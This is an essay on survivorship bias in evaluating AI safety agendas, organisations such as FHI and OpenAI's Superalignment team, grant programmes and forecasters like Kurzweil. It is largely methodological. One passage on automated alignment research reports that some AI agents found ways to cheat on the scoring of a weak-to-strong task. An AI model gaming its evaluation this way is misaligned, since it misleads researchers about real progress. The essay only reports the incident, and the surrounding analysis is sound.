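Three of the agendas counted as alive in 2025 are doubtful cases. Causal foundations has no entry in the 2025 edition, but its working group is listed among Google DeepMind's safety teams. Shard theory has a cross-reference, and a training method that the 2024 edition credited to its descendants is listed under removing dangerous knowledge from models. The 2025 edition names the Center on Long-Term Risk in work on AI personalities and lists one of the researchers from its 2024 entry under theory for groups of AIs. Excluding all three from the survivors would lower the share of agendas still alive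 in 2025 from 67% to 50%.

The boundaries agenda may have merged rather than stopped. A researcher from its earlier entries has a newer essay in the 2025 edition, but the listing doesn't show whether the essay continues the same idea. Counting the agenda as merged, and keeping the three doubtful survivors, would raise the share alive to 72%.

The sharp left turn project was an unusual entry on the 2023 list because the reviewers named its researchers only as past members and its only output was a postmortem. Removing it from the starting population would raise the 2025 survival rate from 67% to 71%.

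In 2023 the reviewers wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" over the previous five years, unless one described them very vaguely. They wondered whether the same would be true in 2028, and suspected that a couple of agendas would still be around. So far, three of the 18 theory agendas still have their own entry under the same name. Whether the field is heading for another complete turnover depends largely on whether merged agendas count as surviving.

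The agendas that disappeared were small. The 2023 reviewers estimated the staff of 16 of the 18 agendas. Of the nine with three people or fewer, five were inactive or untraced by 2025, compared with none of the seven larger ones. If size made no difference, all five would fall in the smaller group only about 3% of the time. However, the three-person cutoff was chosen after the results were known, which weakens this evidence somewhat. Still, an agenda with one or two people can disappear because someone changes jobs, whatever the quality of the idea.

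The table probably makes agendas look more durable than they are, because it starts from agendas that were active in late 2023. Suppose that every year researchers start ten agendas that last one year and ten that last ten years. At any moment, about 10 short-lived agendas and 100 long-lived ones are running. Half of all new agendas are short-lived, but they make up only 9% of a list made on a single day. To learn how long a typical agenda lasts, someone would have to record each one when it begins.

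Theory may also be unusual because it contains many small projects built around one person's idea, while evaluations and interpretability attract large teams at AI companies. The 67% figure therefore may not hold for those fields.

### Why agendas stop

The reviews seldom give a reason for an agenda's end, but they contain enough clues to separate several kinds of ending.

The clearest case of negative results concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that break down the activity inside a language model into separate features, ideally ones that people can understand. Supporters hoped to use them to detect deception and other misbehaviour. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an update titled "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research". Arb Research lists it among the critiques of the approach.

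A team that had worked on the method reported poor results and changed its priorities, which is much better evidence than silence. But it counts only against the practical uses the team tested, and other uses may still work. The title of another critique on the same list states that the sparse autoencoder "bubble" has popped but the method is still promising.

Researchers can also decide that a goal is too hard without showing that it's impossible. In 2023, researchers pursuing the most ambitious form of interpretability aimed to reconstruct everything a neural network had learned, identify any harmful plans and then edit or delete the network. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* noted that most such agendas no longer aimed for a full reconstruction, only for an account good enough to reveal problems such as deception. The 2025 edition had a separate entry for "pragmatic interpretability",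 which covered researchers who use simpler tools on immediate safety problems instead of trying to reverse engineer a network completely.

This looks like a retreat from the original goal, although the entries don't show whether researchers thought it was impossible, too slow or just less useful. The change would not appear in a survival table, because interpretability remained one of the largest areas of safety research. An agenda can keep its name and staff while dropping the aim that a critic said was out of reach. A fair grader would score the 2023 and 2025 aims separately.

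The reviews document no agenda that clearly ended because its money ran out, though some may have. The 2023 reviewers wrote that a lack of money was holding back some good work, and the 2025 edition no longer includes public funding figures. A lack of money does not always stop a project. In 2024 Cadenza, a group of about three people working on ways to detect dishonesty in language models, relied on volunteers and its own funds, and the 2025 edition still lists it among the groups working on lie detectors.

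Sometimes a team breaks up but its research continues elsewhere. The 2024 review's graveyard includes MIRI's work on agent foundations, which involves defining basic concepts such as agency and optimisation, but the reviewers noted that some of the people involved still worked on alignment elsewhere. A year later, Arb Research listed agent foundations as an active agenda with ten outputs.

A reviewer and a commenter on the 2024 edition disagreed over whether OpenAI's Superalignment agenda, which aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research, had stopped. The commenter objected that OpenAI had dissolved the whole team, not just dropped its name, and said they had seen no new work towards the team's stated goal. The reviewer, who was considering the idea rather than the team, replied that related work continued in another OpenAI team and outside the company. The commenter then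 agreed that the agenda was "still very much alive".

Absorption is the most common ending in the theory table, and it can make it hard to tell which part of an idea survived. The 2023 graveyard includes Ajeya Cotra's proposal to practise aligning models that already outperform people at some narrow task. The reviewers thought it might continue as scalable oversight, the broader effort to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If scalable oversight succeeds, Cotra's proposal may deserve some credit, but the reviews don't show how much.

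An agenda can also stop being a separate subject because much of the industry starts building the systems it studied. Researchers once discussed "oracle AI", which would only answer questions, and "tool AI", which people would use as an instrument rather than let act on its own. The 2023 reviewers put both in the graveyard, but explained that almost every large language model now counted as an oracle, and that tool AI amounted to a language model with a particular interface. Safety researchers were interested in these designs because they might be safe, and their wide use does not establish that they are.

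Negative results are the only one of these endings that directly counts against an idea. A decision that the goal was too hard is weaker evidence, since a later team might have better tools. A departure or merger is almost no evidence either way unless the researchers explain the reason for it.

### Agendas that last without being shown right

An agenda's survival is also weak evidence of its success. The 2024 reviewers warned that "activity is not the same as progress", after someone argued against publishing the review because its length might fool people into thinking the field had achieved a lot.

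The number of people working on a method can be a poor guide to its success, as with sparse autoencoders. The reviewers estimated that 10 to 50 full-time researchers worked on them in 2024 and 50 to 100 in 2025, the year Google DeepMind's team made the method a lower priority. These estimates are rough, but they don't suggest that the field as a whole was abandoning the method.

The 2025 entry also lists 44 outputs. Several report problems with the method. The title of one states that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and another finds that a rival technique beats them. These papers may be excellent research, but if the number of outputs is used to measure an agenda's health, papers that expose its flaws count in its favor.

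Commercial value can also keep an agenda going. The largest agenda in the reviews is "iterative alignment", adjusting models until their outputs look the way developers want. The reviewers estimated that more than 500 people worked on it in 2025, with funding from most of the industry. They thought it would make much more capable AI safe only if a long list of assumptions held, including that models would find it hard to deceive people without practice. Companies need this training to sell useful products today, so they would continue it even if some of those assumptions were false.

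Other agendas grow because they are easy to join. In 2023 the reviewers tentatively suggested that mechanistic interpretability already had its fair share of researchers, but they also called it an excellent way into the field, with plenty of ready-made projects for newcomers. A theory that requires years of specialised mathematics would attract fewer people even if it were just as promising.

How much a reader should learn from survival depends on how differently sound and unsound agendas survive. Suppose that 30% of agendas rest on a sound idea. If sound agendas have an 80% chance of lasting two years and unsound ones have a 60% chance, then

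(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 36%

of the survivors are sound. Now suppose that generous funding raises those chances to 95% and 90%. The sound share of survivors is then 31%, barely higher than the 30% at the start. In both cases, about 18% of the agendas that stopped were also sound. Someone who dismissed everything in the graveyard would throw away those ideas with the bad ones.

Criticism can also disappear from the record, making an agenda look less contested than it was. A commenter on the 2024 review said that a critique of question-answer counterfactual intervals seemed to have been deleted by its author, and suggested removing it from the list. The entry now lists no critiques. Arb's 2025 team searched for criticism in several ways but warned that technical critiques were rare and that its coverage was probably severely lacking.

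A better record would give each agenda a permanent entry with its original aim, any later names, the date it stopped and the researchers' own reason for stopping. Readers have proposed parts of this. One suggested in 2023 turning the list into a wiki that researchers could update themselves, and another suggested in 2024 using a public repository that records every change. The 2025 edition has such a repository, with about 3,300 candidate links, so others can check what the reviewers rejected.

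Even with a complete record, someone would still have to judge whether each idea was right. A commenter on the 2023 edition had written about three detailed assessments of other people's agendas, and each took roughly 100 hours, just to explain clearly why the commenter disagreed. Listing the roughly 70 agendas in the 2025 edition took about 140 hours, at two hours an entry. Assessing each of them once at the commenter's rate would take 7,000 hours, or about three and a half years of full-time work.

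## Following closed organisations and funded projects from the start

A research agenda can continue after the organisation that started it closes, and the people who worked there can keep their reputations. Leopold Aschenbrenner had been an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team before he wrote *Situational Awareness*. Both closed in the spring of 2024, about a month apart. His forecasts are still easy to find, but it is harder to find out what FHI and the Superalignment team promised and how much they delivered.

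When an organisation closes, its website may lapse and its internal evaluations may stay on private drives. Few people will write up a failed experiment for an employer that no longer exists. Anyone who judges AI safety organisations by those still open, or by famous former staff of those that closed, therefore needs a separate count that includes the closed organisations.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

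Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, initially for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the main account of its history, was written by an insider and traces the institute's stated aims through archived copies of eight versions of its website. FHI's stated aim in 2005 was to become humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects. By 2017 it was exploring what people could do now to ensure "a long flourishing future", with no deadline or test for either aim.

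Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books, though some of this work may have served mainly to satisfy funders. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the risk of human extinction to a wide audience. Just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff.

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. The Faculty had little capacity to process new hires, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, so a large part of the grant remained unspent. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Dividing FHI's output by the size of its grants would therefore understate how much its researchers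 produced with the money they used.

On Sandberg's account, the closure is almost no evidence about whether FHI's ideas were right. But he worked there for most of its existence, and the Faculty might describe the dispute differently. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. His chapter on FHI's failures covers university politics, poor communication and growing pains, but names no research idea that turned out to be wrong.

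FHI's public record is better preserved than those of most closed organisations. The institute lost the ability to update its website in 2022. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced the site on the day FHI closed. Much of the old material survives in the Wayback Machine. Oxford's repository also holds the final report, Future of Humanity Institute (2024), and lists a deposit date four days before the closure.

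Finding out what happened to everyone who worked at FHI is harder. FHI hired people on contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's rough estimate, offered extensions to about 30% of them. The researchers whom outsiders associate with FHI come largely from those offered extensions. Someone would have to follow the other 70% as well to learn how good FHI was at spotting talent.

FHI's AI governance team, once its largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. A list of today's AI governance organisations would include the centre but not FHI, so it could omit the team's first four years. Sandberg credits FHI with seeding many other organisations and fields, but notes that many of them have different goals.

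### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's promise was much easier to test. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. The company planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a vast scale to do the rest of the work. To succeed, it would also have to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. Few safety agendas have had both a deadline and a test of success. This one's deadline, July 2027, has not yet passed.

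OpenAI also promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over the four years, and said it would share the results broadly. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never came close to getting that share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. One source said the shortage of computing power held back more ambitious ideas.

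The size of the shortfall depends on what OpenAI meant. If OpenAI had spread the promised compute evenly over four years, the team would have received about 4% of the July 2023 total in its ten months of existence. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later found that the team got only 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. If that is a share of the same total, the team received less than half of an even allocation. But OpenAI may have been on schedule when it dissolved the team. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and that it could have meant 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

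Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published the allocations and did not answer Kahn's questions. His sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Departing employees had to sign agreements that allowed OpenAI to take back their shares if they criticised it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never enforced this clause and was changing the paperwork. Even an unenforced clause could have discouraged the people best placed to describe failed projects from doing so.

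### Whether the agenda outlived the team

Gizmodo (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI's other research groups would absorb the work and that co-founder John Schulman would lead research on the risks of more powerful models. By August, Fortune (2024) listed Schulman, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the safety researchers who had left.

Leike had meanwhile joined Anthropic, in his words, "to continue the superalignment mission". His plans for the new team included automated alignment research and using weak models to supervise strong ones (Fortune, 2024), both central to the OpenAI programme.

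He and Kirchner were among the researchers who later tested a version of the automated researcher. In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents the problem from the December 2023 paper. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and a fully trained strong model it closed, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning all. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

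The agents had many more working hours than the two people, and some of them found ways to cheat on the scoring. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best ideas on a full-scale Anthropic model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, which they suspected was caused by their setup. A follow-up from Anthropic in August 2026, which cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 plan, had agents work on ten common alignment failures. The agents' methods beat ideas from experienced researchers, and the best one also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The central idea of the Superalignment plan is therefore still being pursued and has produced results, mostly at a competitor.

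People still disagree about what the closure meant. OpenAI said it was integrating the researchers instead of keeping them apart. The headline of Holmes's article, *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggests some sympathy for that explanation, though he thinks critics have good reason for doubt. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted to put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. In 2026 an OpenAI representative seemed puzzled when the New Yorker asked to meet researchers working on "existential safety", according to Tech Brew. That counts against the idea that the original mission survived inside OpenAI.

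The Decoder set out sceptics' alternative theory that OpenAI had overestimated the danger and was cutting its safety work to match. It quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who argued that groups convinced of an impending evil grow more extreme until their employers sideline them. If he was right, the closure would be some evidence against the team's premise. But the team never properly tested its methods because it did not get its computing power, and an employer can lose patience with a team even when its concerns are correct.

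The reviewer and the commenter disagreed earlier about whether this agenda had stopped because one meant the idea and the other meant the team. A grader can avoid this confusion by recording three outcomes separately: OpenAI did not keep its commitment to the team, the team closed, and the research continued elsewhere. It is not yet known whether anyone will solve the problem by July 2027.

### Taking every case from a list

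FHI and the Superalignment team are a poor sample of closed organisations. Both were famous, so FHI left a long final report and journalists investigated the Superalignment team. A two-person project that ran out of money in 2019 probably has neither a final report nor investigative coverage.

The remedy is to take a complete list from some past date and follow everything on it. The list might be every grant one funder made in a year, or everyone in one intake of a training programme. FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018 and gave young researchers two years at the institute, would suit this well. The list has to date from the start of the programme, because a list made at the end may leave out people who quit.

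The grader should also decide in advance what counts as closing, because this can be disputed. In August 2026 TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* relayed a report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided its work among other groups. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders in each area now reported to its head of safety. There was less doubt that OpenAI had closed its mission alignment team, set up in 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven members had moved elsewhere and that its leader had become "chief futurist". One workable rule is to count a team as closed when it no longer has its own leader, staff and stated task, whatever the company calls the change.

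### The Long-Term Future Fund's grantees

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants for work meant to improve the distant future, much of it on AI safety. Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) names 21 grantees who shared $875,150 and explains the reasons for the grants. A funder's list like this is a convenient starting population because nobody can later leave out the failures unnoticed.

Two years later, Nuño Sempere looked up the results of that grant round and the one from November 2018 for *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and compared what he found with what the grant had seemed likely to achieve.

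| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total graded | 23 | $803,650 |

He left another five grants, worth $195,000, out of the table because he had a conflict of interest.

The grades measure success against expectations, so a modest project could pass by doing what it had set out to do. Several grants did not pay for research. One gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. The average audience for his videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere graded the grant as more successful than expected. He could not tell, however, whether the videos had produced any new researchers or donors. Another grant, of $50,000, kept a community centre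 in Moscow open. The table therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate for safety agendas.

Sempere published his assessments of only those two grants, both of which were successes. He kept the rest private for two decent reasons. A bad review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and his quick judgements might be wrong. But outsiders can't check the unpublished grades, and someone who saw only the two examples would think every grant had worked.

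Sempere noticed that people with experience of the kind of work they proposed did much better than others. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done a review like his. His review would be easy to extend. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists another 13 grantees, who received $415,697, and their projects have now had seven years to produce something.

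### Why unknown outcomes stay in the denominator

Sempere could not learn enough to grade six of the 23 grants (26%). These six were larger than the others, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000, and made up 36% of the money.

Eleven of the 17 grants with a known outcome did at least as well as expected, a success rate of 65%. Using that rate for all the graded grants assumes that the six with unknown outcomes did as well as the rest. If all six failed, the rate is 11 out of 23, or 48%, and if all six succeeded, it is 17 out of 23, or 74%. Including the five conflict-of-interest grants widens the range to between 39% and 79%.

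Sempere mentions a success rate of 30–40% but does not explain how he calculated it. He may have counted all 28 grants. The 11 known successes are 39% of those grants and received 33% of the money.

Leaving out grants with unknown outcomes probably makes a funder's record look better than it is, because people with something to show are more likely to post it online. If all six unknown grants had failed, a success would have been twice as likely as a failure to leave a visible result.

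Counting every unknown as a failure is also wrong. Sempere was at first inclined to, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that people had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. His search had measured how visible the grantees were as well as how much they had achieved.

A grader can narrow the range of possible success rates by tracing a random sample of the grants with unknown outcomes. Suppose a funder made 200 grants, of which 80 succeeded, 60 failed and 60 have no known outcome. The success rate is somewhere between 40% and 70%. The grader picks 15 of the unknown grants at random and contacts those grantees, their colleagues and their former employers until all 15 outcomes are known. If six succeeded, the best estimate is that 24 of the 60 did, which makes the overall rate 104 out of 200, or 52%. Allowing for chance in the sampling, the true rate is probably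 between about 45% and 59%. Random selection matters because the grantees who are easiest to reach are likely to be those who did well.

### What each list leaves out

No list covers everyone who tried to make AI safer.

| Starting list | Who or what is on it | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public grant database | Projects that one funder chose to support | Rejected applicants, volunteers, private grants and teams inside companies |
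| Programme intake | Everyone who started a course or fellowship | Rejected applicants and people who entered the field another way |
| Conference attendance list | People who were interested at that date | People without an invitation or the money to travel, and the projects attendees worked on |
| Company register | Organisations with their own legal identity | University institutes, teams inside companies and people working alone |

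A company register would not list either organisation described above, because FHI was part of Oxford and the Superalignment team was part of OpenAI. A grader using Open Philanthropy's grants would find FHI but not the Superalignment team. Conference lists are useful for questions about communities, such as whether the people Dylan Matthews met in 2015 were typical, but less useful for judging projects.

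A funder's list of grants also depends on how much money the funder happened to have. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund had already closed its applications when an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived, and the fund reopened them for two weeks. Without that donation, some of the projects Sempere graded might not have been on the list.

The most serious omission is the rejected applicants, because a list of grantees alone can't show whether a funder chose well. Suppose a fund receives 100 applications and supports 20, of which ten succeed. If 40 of the 80 rejected projects found other money and also succeeded, the fund picked no better than a lottery would have. If only eight of the 80 succeeded, either the fund chose well or its money helped its grantees succeed.

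Funders usually keep rejected applications confidential, for much the same reason that Sempere kept his reviews private. Funders could still follow up everyone who applied in a given year and publish only the totals, though this would miss work that was never submitted to a funder.

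## Estimating how far reputations are distorted

No list of AI forecasters, grants or agendas is complete, so a grader needs to estimate how much the missing cases could change the result. Nobody appears to have compared a full population of AI forecasts with the subset that survived. Researchers in medicine and finance have made such comparisons, using records that include the failures.

### Drug trials and share prices

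A company that wants American approval for a drug must report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) treated the FDA's files as the complete set of trials and looked for each of the 74 in medical journals. The FDA had judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those published in journals were presented as positive.

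*In the Literature* (2009) gives the counts behind those percentages. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials but only 14 of the other 36, and presented 11 of those 14 as positive. A positive trial was therefore 2.5 times as likely to be published as any other. If every article had agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73%, would have been reported as positive. The 11 articles that presented other trials as positive raised that share to 94%, so missing trials and favorable reporting each added a little over 20 percentage points.

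Overall, journals overstated the effect of antidepressants by 32%, but the error varied by drug. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* found no unpublished trials for fluoxetine, while 67% of those for bupropion were unpublished. A doctor who used journals to rank the drugs would have compared a complete record with a mostly missing one. Even for fluoxetine, the effect in the FDA's data was 10% smaller than the published one, which missing trials can't explain.

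The bias also changes over time. In an update under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Articles accurately reported 47% of the trials that were not positive, up from 11% for the older drugs. The overstatement of the drugs' effect fell by half, and almost disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* found that only four of 24 trials were unpublished. The average effect in the published trials was about twice that in the unpublished ones, but so few trials were missing that the journals overstated the overall effect only slightly.

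In finance, survivorship bias often comes from starting with today's list of successful companies. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann, 2008) compares two imaginary investors who each put equal sums into the 500 companies of the S&P 500 share index in January 2001. The first used the index's membership at that time and earned 2.3% a year until the end of 2006, enough to turn $100 into about $115. The second knew in advance what the membership would be at the end of 2006 and earned 6.4% a year, enough to turn $100 into about $145. Someone who looks up the past forecasts of today's best-known AI commentators is selecting forecasters the way the second investor selected companies.

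Survivorship can also create false evidence of skill. Daniel and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Brown and co-authors, which found that survivorship bias in mutual fund data could be strong enough to explain earlier evidence that returns were predictable.

Large heart trials illustrate the danger of choosing a test after seeing the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their main outcome in advance.

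Unpublished trials are an unlikely explanation for the decline, because researchers had published 88% of the trials. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on another measure of heart health, so they might have reported success in almost half if they could have chosen the main outcome afterwards. A grader who sees the outcomes before choosing which of a forecaster's claims to test has the same freedom. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline, because other things also changed around 2000, including the quality of ordinary heart care.

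None of these figures can be used to correct for the bias in AI forecasts. Researchers got different results for antidepressants and antipsychotics using the same method, and AI forecasting differs from either much more than they differ from each other. A drug trial also has a defined outcome and a regulator that knows it took place. Investment funds often close after poor returns, whereas a forecaster can be wrong for decades and keep publishing. The comparisons show that the bias can be large or negligible, and that a grader can't tell which from the surviving cases alone.

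### Working backwards from a visible hit rate

Suppose a grader knows that a forecaster made 60 forecasts, finds 40 of them, and judges 24 right. The hit rate among the forecasts found is 60%. The true rate could be as low as 40% (24 out of 60) if all 20 missing forecasts were wrong, or as high as 73% (44 out of 60) if all 20 were right. These bounds require no assumption about why the forecasts are missing.

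To get a single estimate, the grader has to assume how many times as likely a right forecast was to survive as a wrong one (r/w in the visible hit rate formula). Dividing the visible odds of being right (24 to 16, or 1.5) by r/w gives the true odds.

| Assumed r/w | True hit rate | Missing forecasts that were right | Missing forecasts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 73% | 20 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 67% | 16 | 4 |
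| 1 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | 43% | 2 | 18 |
| 2.25 | 40% | 0 | 20 |

If there were really 60 forecasts, the ratio must fall within this range. The antidepressant ratio of 2.5, for example, would imply a hit rate of 37.5%, but the forecaster's hit rate can't be below 40%. A ratio borrowed from another field can therefore contradict the grader's own count.

The bounds depend on an accurate count of the forecasts made. If the forecaster made 80 forecasts instead of 60, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Without any count, it could be anywhere from close to zero to close to 100%, because any number of forecasts could be missing.

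### How many missing failures would reverse a ranking

Readers often care more about which forecaster was better than about each one's exact hit rate. A grader can test a ranking by asking how many failures would have to be missing from the leader's record for the ranking to be wrong.

In one hypothetical case, two forecasters have 40 surviving forecasts each. The leader got 24 right (60%) and the rival 20 (50%). If the rival's record is complete, adding eight missing failures to the leader's record would lower the leader's score to 24 out of 48, equal to the rival's 50%, and a ninth would put the rival ahead. If both records have gaps, the order changes only if r/w is more than 1.5 times as large for the leader as for the rival. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs.

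| Leader's visible hit rate | Rival's hit rate | Missing failures that would level the scores | Share of the leader's record missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 4 | 9% |
| 60% | 50% | 8 | 17% |
| 60% | 40% | 20 | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 24 | 38% |
| 90% | 50% | 32 | 44% |

If the leader deleted forecasts at the rate found among currency traders, a little under 5%, about two would be missing, too few to reverse any of these rankings. But about 23% of web pages from 2013 had neither a live copy nor an archived one ten years later. If the leader lost that share of forecasts, and all of the lost ones were wrong, 12 failures would be missing, enough to reverse the first two rankings in the table but not the other three.

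The ranking of Arthur C. Clarke above Isaac Asimov is much more fragile. Clarke's overall hit rate was slightly higher, but fifteen more wrong predictions would put him behind. The graders had searched only about a third of the science fiction writers' non-fiction, so their counts are not enough to conclude that Clarke was the better forecaster.

A ranking that passes this test can still be due to luck. With 40 forecasts each, two equally skilled people will often end up ten percentage points apart, so the grader should also shrink each person's score toward the group average.

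### Giving more weight to forecasts that were likely to vanish

If some kinds of forecast are harder to find, a grader can count each of those found as several. Wald did this when he used 20 returning planes with two hits to represent all the planes hit twice, including those that didn't return.

Suppose the 60 forecasts consist of 20 in published papers and 40 in blog posts. The grader finds all 20 from the papers, of which 15 were right, and half of those from the posts, of which 9 were right. The visible hit rate is again 24 out of 40. Since a blog forecast had only a 50% chance of being found, each one counts twice:

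(15 + 9/0.5) / 60 = 33/60 = 55%

The estimate falls from 60% to 55% because blog forecasts were less accurate and harder to find.

Economists use more elaborate versions of this method. Daniel and colleagues describe one that estimates each fund's chance of survival from its past returns, its age and the state of the economy. A similar model for AI forecasts could start from the finding that tweets disappear more often from new accounts with few followers. The grader would also need dated lists of old forecasts to see which had vanished.

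Reweighting fails if the lost forecasts differ from the surviving ones of the same kind. If the blogger deleted posts because they were wrong, doubling the survivors keeps the bias. A model can also get the direction of the bias wrong. Hedge funds report their returns to databases voluntarily, and those with poor results may prefer to hide them, but some with excellent results also don't report because they have less need to attract investors. Forecasters can also fall silent for different reasons. Some may be embarrassed by their errors, but Daniel Kokotajlo published less because OpenAI had hired him.

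Weighting can't correct for a group of forecasts if none of them survive. Suppose the same forecaster also made 30 forecasts in confidential company documents, and the grader has seen none of them. Their chance of being found is zero, so the grader can't divide by it to calculate a weight. Even if the estimate of 33 correct public forecasts is right, the hit rate across all 90 could be anywhere from 37% to 70%. Groups with a very small chance of being found are almost as much of a problem. If a grader finds one podcast forecast out of an estimated 50, that forecast counts 50 times, and its grade could decide the whole result.

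### Ray Kurzweil's many scores

Missing forecasts may matter less than how graders read the surviving ones. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is a good test because it contains many predictions for 2009, none of which could be removed after publication.

Early in 2010, a blogger listed seven of those predictions that seemed to be wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil replied that the book had made 108 predictions and that 102 of them (94%) were entirely or essentially correct. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions in the same book and marked 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The share he graded entirely or essentially correct had fallen to 86%.

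Stuart Armstrong, who also analysed the MIRI collection of AI forecasts, organised an independent assessment in 2013. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine volunteers graded 172 statements from the book on a five-point scale from true to false. They marked 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through another website, marked 30% as true or weakly true and 57% as false or weakly false.

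Dan Luu's figure of 7% comes from a different list. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86% claim and supported it with Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded that list, which includes predictions for 2019, and found 4 of 59 correct. Adding three more that someone could defend would raise the score to 7 of 62, or 11%. The drop from 86% to 7% therefore reflects both a stricter grader and a different set of predictions.

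| Grader | Predictions | Counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Entirely correct | 78% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Second volunteer group | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
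| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia | Correct | 7% |

The first five rows all concern the same book, so selection of predictions explains little of the differences among them. Missing cases alone would lower Kurzweil's 86% to 42% only if he had left out about 155 predictions, all of them wrong, which is more than he counted in the book.

Much of the disagreement is over what ordinary words mean. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" by 2009, and counted this as correct because makers of image sensors and some other parts used them. IEEE Spectrum cited a market survey forecasting that even in 2015 such chips would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest. Kurzweil also counted his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye as correct because a few products existed, and pointed out that he had never said they would be common.

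Luu sometimes errs in the other direction. Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong because the "and" required both parts to be true, and the part about genetic algorithms failed. But neural networks were in wide use by 2019, and that part of the prediction is better evidence of whether Kurzweil understood where AI was going.

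Splitting a prediction into separate claims can also inflate a forecaster's score. The book forecast that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so the forecaster got half marks for a passage whose only bold claim had failed. Luu noticed something similar across the Wikipedia list, where the correct predictions tended to be safe ones, such as that there would be no global economic collapse.

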